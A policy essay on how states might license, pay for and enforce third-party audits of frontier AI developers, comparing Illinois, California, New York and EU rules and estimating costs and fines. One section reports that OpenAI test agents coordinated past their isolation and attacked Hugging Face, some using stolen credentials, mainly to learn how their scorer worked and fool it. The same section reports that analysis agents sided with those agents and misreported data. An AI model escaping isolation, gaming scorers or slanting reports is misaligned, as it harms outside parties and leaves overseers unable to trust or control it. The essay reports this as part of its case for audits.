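In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Each regulator would write detailed rules and enforce them on its clients, while the government supervised the regulators and withdrew licences from those that failed.

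Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and agencies don't know enough to write good technical rules for AI, and that an industry left to regulate itself isn't accountable to voters. In their scheme, elected representatives would still choose the goals, and competition would give private regulators a reason to invent better methods. For example, a regulator that checked every release log with software could charge less than a rival that sent ten people for a month.

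The scheme works best when the government can measure results. A regulator of self-driving cars might have to keep its clients' crashes below a certain number per million miles, and the government could count the crashes. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. If a lax regulator's clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophes after five years (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). The government would therefore have to judge the regulator's methods directly, which takes much of the expertise that the government was assumed to lack.

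A regulator with three or four large clients would also find it hard to punish any of them. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC officially recognized the agencies, but banks chose and paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed. In a regulatory market, the threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a regulator from being this lenient. The threat will work only if the government would withdraw the licence of a regulator that oversees a third of the industry.

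### Public bodies that test models themselves

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ their own scientists to test frontier models. They don't need developers' fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that a private auditor would rarely see. In 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found a way to combine flaws in ChatGPT Agent into an attack that took over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a working day.

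These bodies began work through voluntary agreements, so a developer could decide what to show them and when. They also depend on whichever government is in power. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its priorities. The bodies' tests do not examine the company's own conduct.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk American industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, to find out when the state should do such work itself. It splits each audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to check, risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, or the industry had only a few large companies. In aviation,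 public officials took a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the security evidence, and officials only judged the auditors.

Frontier AI scores high on most of these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those in which testers see some or all of a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit the company's governance and security, and test models from the outside as a customer would. By this reasoning, a private auditor could check the safety officer's sign-off, but a government scientist should help test whether the model gives weapons advice.

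The study supports this recommendation less strongly than it may appear to. It describes who does what in nine regimes but doesn't measure whether the more public ones prevented more harm. Instead, it assumes that a regime works well if the auditors suit the conditions of the industry. The recommendation still seems right to me as a starting point for a statute, mainly because the information is secret.

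The state would also have to pay for a public body, which Stein and colleagues estimate could need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU.

### What went wrong at Boeing

Aviation also provides a famous example of failed delegation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners but lets some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed its employees who did this work, and the FAA was supposed to supervise them.

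Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

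The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much, and that some Boeing employees who were meant to represent the agency had failed to pass on what they knew. The committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

An outside audit firm would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, since its staff don't report to the developer's managers. But the FAA also didn't fully understand a new feature whose risks it had left others to assess, and hiring an outside firm wouldn't fix that. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. It also barred the FAA from delegating work on certain critical new features until the agency had checked the assumptions about how people would respond to those features. A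 state could follow the same rule for AI by having its own experts review the safety case for a new kind of capability, such as a model that can run experiments without supervision, and leaving the familiar parts to private auditors.

### California's SB 813

California considered something close to a regulatory market in Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 but ended up with a voluntary scheme. The proposal replaced the bill's original, unrelated text in 2025 and became less ambitious with successive versions.

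Under the bill's first AI version, the attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have certified AI models against its own plan for reducing risk, and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. A Senate analysis names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of the bill.

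The certificate would have given developers strong legal protection. If a hospital had sued a developer because attackers used the developer's model to shut down the hospital's computers, certification would have been a defence under the first AI version. An amendment weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The hospital could have tried to rebut that presumption, but this would have been difficult without access to the developer's internal records.

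The presumption would have made lenient certifiers extremely attractive to companies, and the people harmed by a bad certificate would have borne much of the loss, though supporters can argue that companies need some reward for volunteering. McNerney's January 2026 proposal dropped the presumption and instead called for a state commission to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). By the summer, the proposal also called for the commission to write standards, including an "advanced safety standard" that went beyond compliance with the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

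Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards. The Senate approved the amended bill by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September. The enacted SB 813 gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for IVOs covering their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO can still take payment from those companies at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the assessment's result.

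The agency must also decide when to suspend an IVO or end its designation. It must consider factors including false statements in audit reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO reports to the state every year on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to report what it found at any developer.

No developer has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer in the example could show the court its audit, and the hospital could argue that the auditor had examined the wrong model. This rule is fairer than a presumption but gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit. Designation as an IVO may prove most useful in Illinois, where a developer must find an auditor with "demonstrated competence" and could cite California's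 approval as evidence.

### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1405, had agreed in June to make the two bills work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

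A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of the safety officer's sign-off would seem to qualify, because California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their frameworks. It is less clear whether an audit under the Illinois act needs a registered auditor. Auditors who register are asked which California laws they work under, which suggests that "state law" means California law. AB 1405 also provides that it doesn't impede audits required by other laws that become operative before its own "effective dates", and the Illinois duty starts in 2028, a year before the ban on unregistered auditors. But an Illinois auditor examines many of the same controls, so a cautious firm would register anyway.

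To register, an auditor submits its certifications, a short description of its services, and a procedure that names the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about their reliability. Registration doesn't involve an examination, and the agency publishes the submission with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not examine its own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone who had a material role at the developer in the matters under audit during the preceding 12 months. Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the developer while they work on the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted text allows them to apply as soon as their work on the audit ends.

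The auditor must also describe what it did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received, which Illinois doesn't expressly require. Unfortunately, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer.

The agency can investigate an auditor when somebody reports misconduct. It can refer the case to the attorney general and, after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem, remove it from the register. Removal is a serious penalty because an unregistered firm cannot sell covered audits. But the law doesn't provide for routine inspections of finished audits. A developer has no reason to complain about a lenient report, and outsiders may never see the report. The people most likely to report misconduct are the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

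Licensed accountants largely follow their own profession's rules instead. If the agency decides that an accounting firm has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This avoids subjecting one firm to two sets of rules, but a board that supervises accountants may struggle to judge whether a test of a model's biological abilities was sound.

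California estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered that cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would be a heavy burden for a small research group.

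### New York's proposal for accredited verifiers

Senator Gounardes's bill on third-party verification, S10373, goes further than either California law. It has a companion in the Assembly, A11636. The Senate bill was still in committee when Smith Moses listed it, and it will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026, when the two-year session ends.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require every large frontier developer to hire a verifier each year to report on whether the developer had followed its framework. The verifier would have to list "any instances of noncompliance", with no exception for immaterial ones. It would also identify parts of the framework too unclear to assess, check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and report any public statements about catastrophic risk that contradicted its findings. The Illinois act doesn't expressly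 require its auditors to identify unclear parts of the framework or check redactions.

At first, a developer could choose any verifier that had no financial stake in the developer. By July 2028, the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services would write rules for accrediting verifiers based on their expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest. From January 2029, developers could use only accredited verifiers. The office would also decide how much access verifiers must get, when to revoke an accreditation, and whether verifiers' staff must wait before taking a job with a developer.

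The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing the report. The office and the attorney general could inspect the full report on request. That would let officials compare the evidence with the conclusion, as a PCAOB inspector does, although the bill doesn't require them to. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers.

| | Illinois act | California's two laws | New York bill |
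|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | yes, from 2028 | no | yes |
| State approval of auditors | none | registration from 2029, optional IVO designation | accreditation, compulsory from 2029 |
| State access to the full report | no express right | no express right | on request |
| Routine inspection of auditors' work | none | none | none required, though the office could add it |
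| Main sanction on a bad auditor | none specified | removal from the register, loss of designation | loss of accreditation |

### External evaluators and the scientific panel in the EU

The European Union combines private evaluators with a public body that can test models itself. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

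Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, failed to find a qualified evaluator, but they must then take the extra uncertainty into account. With so few evaluators available, the second exception could become common. These are evaluations rather than audits, so they couldn't replace the Illinois requirement.

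The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts chosen by the European Commission. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could also fine developers of these models from August 2026.

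EU officials can repeat a doubtful test, which gives them a way to catch an evaluator's mistakes that the American state laws lack. This works only if somebody notices a reason to doubt the test. The panel's experts work outside the companies, so an alert is most likely to come from public information or a leak.

### Whether such schemes are premature

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments made clear that audits were voluntary. It called the scheme "premature" because California hadn't yet decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. It feared that official approval would favour certain methods before anyone knew which were best. It also expected companies to buy audits to protect themselves once courts could consider them. According to Citizen Portal's summary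 of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature too, and predicted that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust".

At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, replied that business could not work without audited financial statements. The comparison is fair as a goal, but financial auditors had far more settled standards than AI auditors have. NYU Stern gave a better reply in Illinois, that the law leaves time to prepare. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported the two bills as complementary.

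Events have also weakened the argument for waiting. MLex (2026) connects legislators' distrust of self-assessment to the break-ins by OpenAI's agents during testing. Newsom also cited "recent incidents" when signing the bills (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). California's timetable is late for Illinois, where the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. That date is the deadline for California's IVO criteria and falls a year before California's register becomes compulsory.

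The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, makes a stronger point about quality. SB 813 sets no minimum experience for an IVO and doesn't require anyone to validate its methods independently, so the alliance warns that official approval could make a weak auditor look good. The obvious remedy is stricter public supervision, yet the alliance welcomed the removal of the commission that would have written standards. It prefers risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which may well improve safety but are still self-assessments.

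Supervision can also begin before good standards exist. The PCAOB started in 2003 by adopting the accounting profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, then replaced many of them over the following years. A state supervisor could do the same with the first AI auditors' methods. It could inspect each of the 2028 audits, publish the weaknesses it found, and write rules for the following year to address the most common ones.

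## What audits cost and whether there are enough auditors

No developer has yet bought an audit under the Illinois act, so nobody knows what one will cost. The auditor's fee will be only part of the total.

| Cost | Who probably pays | Known figures |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | the developer | none for a compulsory audit of a frontier developer |
| Computing, for tests and for reading records | the developer, directly or through the fee | about $400,000 for one six-day investigation |
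| Developer's own staff time | the developer | none |
| Secure rooms, equipment and accounts | mostly the developer | none |
| Delay to releases | the developer and its customers | none |
| The regulator's work | all large developers | none in the act |

The Illinois act requires each large developer to pay its "pro rata share" of the state agency's expected spending that year to administer it, plus any deficit from earlier years. The act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue, which could matter a great deal to the smallest company covered. If the agency spent $3 million a year on six developers, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If shares followed revenue, a company with $500 million of the six developers' combined $500 billion in revenue would pay $3,000.

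Some tests also need expensive materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes plans for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody has made public. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Buying ten such flaws for a test could cost up to $1 million, not counting the cost of running it. An Illinois auditor would seldom need to build a test like this, because the audit checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

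### METR's six days at OpenAI

The $400,000 figure comes from METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym, many of which were impossible to complete as intended. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

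Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. At an assumed rate of $4,000 a day each, the three investigators' time on site would have cost $72,000.

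The computing cost so much because the three investigators had far too much text to read themselves: more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR thinks the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

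The credits would have been much less useful without OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. It also let them use the model without the filters that block work on cyberattacks, which METR calls crucial. Evaluators often work under much tighter limits. Axios reports that many share a single connection with a usage cap, and that some now get days instead of weeks to test a new model.

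METR acknowledged weaknesses in this method. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost all the others ran an unreleased research model. METR found that its analysis agents often sided with the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, partly because the other attackers had approved the change.

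One analysis agent also left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR took a while to catch some of these errors and expects that others remain. It saw no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that their reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticizing the field for "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

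Most of the extra four days went into getting better data. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler, broader search. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could use the same check on any list of records a developer supplies. If METR had agreed to two days for a fixed price, it would have had to publish with the poorer data or absorb the cost of going back.

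METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though the investigators stand by their conclusions. Compulsory audits would reduce this pressure, since a developer could not respond to a harsh report by refusing the next audit.

The investigation mainly covered one week and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them, so a full audit could need several such investigations. But many of an auditor's questions can be answered with almost no computing. For example, checking forty release approvals against server logs takes a few people a few weeks. The computing bill depends mostly on how much of the models' own behaviour the auditor has to examine.

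The auditor also has to decide which model should read the transcripts. A competing company's model would be more independent than the developer's own, but no developer would want to send its transcripts to a rival. A downloadable model running on the developer's premises would avoid both problems, although it might be less capable. Auditors could at least use one to recheck a sample of the conclusions.

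### Financial and platform audits as comparisons

The closest thing in finance to an Illinois audit is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It requires a listed company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting, and for larger companies it also requires an outside auditor to examine those controls. The SEC predicted in 2003 that the managers' part would cost about $91,000 per company each year. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, then surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion and found they had spent an average of $4.36 million on compliance in the first year. About $1.3 million of this was the auditor's fee for the extra work.

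The association represents people who disliked the requirement, and its members reported their own costs, so the survey may overstate them, but the official forecast was clearly far too low. Less than a third of the money went to the auditor, and most of the rest went to the companies' own staff and other outside help. AI developers should probably expect something similar, especially those that have never written their procedures down.

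Costs can also fall with experience. In 2007 the PCAOB told auditors to focus on the controls where a failure would matter most, and a later SEC survey found that average compliance costs had dropped by about a fifth. More recently, the US Government Accountability Office found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, for companies that had just lost their exemption from the auditor's examination. That is a modest sum, but these companies already had financial auditors who knew them well and had detailed standards to follow. The first auditor of an AI developer will lack both that familiarity and such standards.

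The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an annual audit of how they manage risks such as illegal content. Platforms generally don't publish what they pay for these audits, which might otherwise be a better comparison because the auditors examine algorithms as well as paperwork. More is known about the fee that platforms owe the European Commission for supervision. It cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company without profits pays nothing. Illinois has no such limit, and a developer that loses money will still owe its share.

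### An estimate for a company with $500 million in revenue

Audit costs would burden a company just above the Illinois threshold most. In the estimate below, only METR's computing bill is a real figure, and the other figures are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

| Cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's staff | 4 people for 8 weeks at $10,000 a week each: $320,000 | 10 people for 26 weeks at $20,000 a week each: $5.2 million |
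| Computing | a quarter of METR's bill: $100,000 | five times METR's bill: $2 million |
| Developer's staff | 2,000 hours at $150: $300,000 | 10,000 hours at $300: $3 million |
| Secure access | a room, laptops and background checks: $50,000 | separate servers and monitoring: $500,000 |
| Regulator's charge | $2 million shared equally by ten developers: $200,000 | $6 million shared equally by six: $1 million |
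| Total | $970,000 | $11.7 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The budget in the low column would cover something like an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditor mostly accepts what the company reports. The high column includes half a year of fieldwork. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI falls in between, with six people working for four months, or about 100 person-weeks. At $15,000 per person-week, that would cost $1.5 million. Adding $400,000 for computing, $800,000 for the developer's staff, $150,000 for secure access and $400,000 for the regulator brings the total to $3.25 million, or 0.65% of revenue.

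This is a real expense, but a small one compared with the cost of building the models. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second needs about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, one training run at the legal threshold would cost about $56 million, or 17 times as much as the audit. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, even the high estimate of the audit's cost is less than 0.06% of revenue. That developer's audit would probably cost more than a smaller company's, since it has more models and staff to examine, but it is unlikely to cost 40 times more.

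The table leaves out delay because an Illinois auditor can't hold up a release. If a law made developers wait, delay could easily become the largest cost. If a new model would raise annual revenue by 20%, each month of waiting would cost the $500 million company about $8.3 million in sales and the $20 billion company about $333 million. Developers therefore have much stronger grounds to object to slow testing before release than to an annual audit.

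### How many auditors Illinois needs

There is no official count of large frontier developers. Illinois will require them to file disclosure statements from January 2027 and will have to publish a list of those that do. Until then, a reasonable minimum is the six companies that made safety commitments to the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and some Chinese developers may also qualify, which would bring the total to about ten.

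Ten audits at 100 person-weeks each would take 1,000 person-weeks, or about 22 people working full time for a year. The low and high assumptions give 7 and 58 people. The large accounting firms employ hundreds of thousands of people, but these auditors would have to understand both auditing and frontier models, have no recent ties to the developer, and accept less than an AI company would pay them.

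Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there are not enough AI auditors for a demanding system of audits, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuing audits "a really intensive ask" but thought a strong effort could overcome the difficulties.

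No single kind of firm has all the skills.

| Possible auditor | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | many staff trained to sample records and test controls | experts who can judge a test of biological or hacking abilities |
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo | deep knowledge of frontier models | enough staff, and practice at auditing a whole company's compliance |
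| Cybersecurity firms, such as CrowdStrike | skill at reconstructing events from logs and guarding secrets | experience with how models behave and how developers make safety decisions |

Developers already combine security firms with AI research groups. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had CrowdStrike validate key findings and had METR and Redwood study the models' behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A joint team led by an accounting or security firm would also suit audits in Illinois.

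Demand is also growing quickly. The six companies promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledge could still help Illinois, since auditors hired under it would have a year to learn how a developer works before the state's duty begins.

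A bill in Massachusetts would require far more work. According to Irwin, it combines an annual compliance audit with independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If each evaluation took four people six weeks, three a year at ten developers would add 720 person-weeks, or another 16 full-time people. Accountants can't do these evaluations, so all 16 would have to be technical experts, who are scarce. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the work until there are enough private organizations. This seems wise, though the government would be recruiting from the same small group of experts.

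Some evaluators also face political opposition. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long been concerned with risks from AI. An evaluator's beliefs don't show that its measurements are wrong, and if officials or developers rejected everyone with such ties, they could lose many of the people who have worked on catastrophic risk the longest.

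New auditors will also need better methods, because AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). This gap affects technical evaluation more than checks on a company's conduct.

### How accreditation affects entry

Compulsory accreditation would keep out some bad auditors, but it would also raise the cost of entering a market with perhaps ten clients. If a firm spent $500,000 on accreditation and did two audits a year for three years, it would have to add about $83,000 to the price of each to recover the cost. A firm that did one audit in three years would have to add the whole $500,000. Accreditation would therefore favour a few large firms, and a developer that disliked its auditor would have few others to choose from.

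*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced registration and inspections for auditors. The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. Losing auditors can therefore improve audit quality, but thousands of companies needed financial audits, and plenty of competent firms remained. Losing three of the five firms able to audit AI developers would be much more serious.

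Entry requirements also affect the supply of auditors. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include EY, a possible auditor, objected that California's SB 813 required too little experience. Requiring a record of comparable work makes sense in a mature profession, but in 2028 it would exclude nearly everyone, since nobody will have completed a compulsory audit of a frontier developer. A state could instead accredit the first firms provisionally, based on their staff and methods, and renew the approval only after inspecting a finished audit.

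### Small companies and duplicate audits

Without the revenue threshold, audits could be a heavy burden on small companies, because much of the expense is fixed. A $1 million audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a startup that earned $10 million, but the Illinois threshold is $500 million. Congress and the SEC similarly exempted many smaller listed companies from having an auditor examine their financial controls.

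The threshold creates a sudden jump in cost. A developer with $499 million in revenue pays nothing for an audit, while one with $501 million might pay more than $3 million. A state could soften this by limiting a newly covered company's first-year audit to its most capable models. It could also divide the regulator's costs among covered companies according to their revenue.

No developer yet has to pay for the same audit twice, because Illinois is the only state that requires these audits. That would change if Massachusetts and New York passed their bills, since the Illinois act lets developers substitute an equivalent federal rule but not an audit done for another state.

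Even without formal recognition, a developer could hire one auditor to do the fieldwork once and write a report for each state. The three existing state laws require nearly the same framework, so most of the evidence would be the same. If the fieldwork and first report cost $1.5 million and each additional report cost $100,000, covering three states would cost $1.7 million, compared with $4.5 million for three separate audits. This arrangement would fail if the states accredited different auditors, required them to examine different months, or barred them from sharing evidence with other states.

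Mutual recognition would remove most of these obstacles. Each state would accept an audit by a firm that another state had accredited if it covered the same duties, and would ask for a supplement only where its own law went further. The Business Software Alliance would prefer to rely on international standards and accreditation, which could eventually spare developers from repeating audits in other countries too. But states would need a way to withdraw recognition. Otherwise any developer could hire an auditor accredited by the most lenient state, and the other states would have to accept the audit.

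## From audit finding to penalty

An auditor who finds a violation at an AI developer cannot fine the company or order it to change anything. The finding leads to a penalty only if it reaches an official in readable form, the official decides to pursue it, and a court agrees. In Illinois, the process can stop at any of these points, and the fine is small.

### How a finding becomes a fine in Illinois

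Suppose an auditor discovers in September 2028 that a developer released a model in March before its safety officer had approved it. If the auditor considers the breach material, the report has to describe it. The developer then has 30 days to post a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state. Withholding the report would bring a fine, so the developer will probably publish a copy, but it may black out the model's name and the dates as trade secrets.

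Nobody has to act on an audit finding. The state agency can't fine a developer for breaking its own framework. The only penalty the Illinois General Assembly lets the agency impose by itself, after a hearing, is $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid fees. For a skipped review, the agency would have to persuade the attorney general to sue. Only the attorney general can do so, and may decline because nobody was harmed or because other cases seem more urgent. Members of the public who read the audit report can't sue over the violation.

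The act also doesn't authorize a court to order a correction. A court can fine the developer but can't use the act to make it retest the model or withdraw it. The developer can ignore the auditor's recommendations too, though next year's auditor may report that it did. The attorney general might obtain an order under another law, since the act leaves existing remedies in place. Illinois's consumer fraud law, for example, allows injunctions against deceptive business practices, but a skipped review that the company never discussed in public might not count as deception. The more realistic way to get a correction is probably a settlement in which the developer agrees to retest the model in exchange for a smaller fine.

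Some violations carry no fine. The penalty clause covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, missing audits, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework. It omits retaliation against whistleblowers, so an employee fired for whistleblowing would have to rely on other laws. The clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid a critical safety incident would break the act but face no penalty under the clause.

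A favourable audit doesn't prevent a fine. The auditor decides whether the developer "substantially complied", but the penalty clause covers any failure to follow the framework, and the fine depends on how severe the failure was. The attorney general could therefore sue over a breach that the auditor left out as immaterial, though the office would have to learn of it from somebody else.

### The expected penalty

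A simple way to estimate deterrence is to multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it:

expected penalty = probability of being caught and sanctioned × fine

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever it gained more than this. The percentages below are assumptions, but fairly generous ones for a new law with inexperienced auditors.

| Step | What can stop it | Assumed chance of success |
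|---|---|---|
| The auditor finds the breach | the model is outside the scope or the sample | 50% |
| The auditor reports it | the auditor judges it immaterial | 80% |
| An official investigates | redactions hide the details, or nobody reads the report closely | 50% |
| The attorney general sues | the office has more urgent cases | 50% |
| The court imposes the maximum fine | the court finds no violation, or only a mild one | 80% |

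Multiplied together, these give a probability of 8%. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is $80,000.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the full $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. If a new model would raise that revenue by 20%, each day of earlier release brings in about $274,000. With an 8% chance of punishment, the expected fine is $80,000, which equals the added sales from releasing the model about seven hours early. A certain fine would offset less than four days of added sales. The gain in profit would be smaller than the gain in sales used here. However, a proper review of biological-weapons tests could easily take two weeks. Skipping it would bring in about $3.8 million in sales, and with an 8% chance of punishment, the fine would have to be about $48 million to outweigh that.

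Better enforcement would help only modestly, because the bigger problem is the size of the fine. If officials had to read every audit report in full and answer it publicly, the chance of an investigation might rise from 50% to 90%. The overall probability of a penalty would then be about 14% and the expected penalty $144,000, which is still only about 13 hours of extra sales. The state should impose this requirement anyway.

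The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Each one after the first can cost up to $3 million. If a developer skipped ten reviews and each counted separately, the maximum would be $28 million, or 5.6% of revenue for the company with $500 million in revenue. If the court treated the ten as a single failure to follow the framework, the maximum would be $1 million. The act doesn't specify how to count them, or whether a "subsequent" violation must come after a penalty for an earlier one. A single skipped review could also bring two penalties if the company had told the public that it reviewed every model.

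Companies don't decide everything by this arithmetic. Many lawyers would refuse to approve a deliberate breach whatever the fine, and an executive who ordered one could lose their job. Small fines probably weaken compliance most in decisions that nobody has to describe as a breach, such as how many people to assign to safety reviews before a busy launch.

Much larger fines would also give developers more reason to weaken their promises, so a legislature that wanted a $48 million fine would need to require some minimum content in the frameworks.

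### Fines under the EU AI Act

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for an intentional or negligent violation. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | 18 hours of sales | 26 minutes |
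| Illinois, each later violation: $3 million | 2.2 days | 79 minutes |
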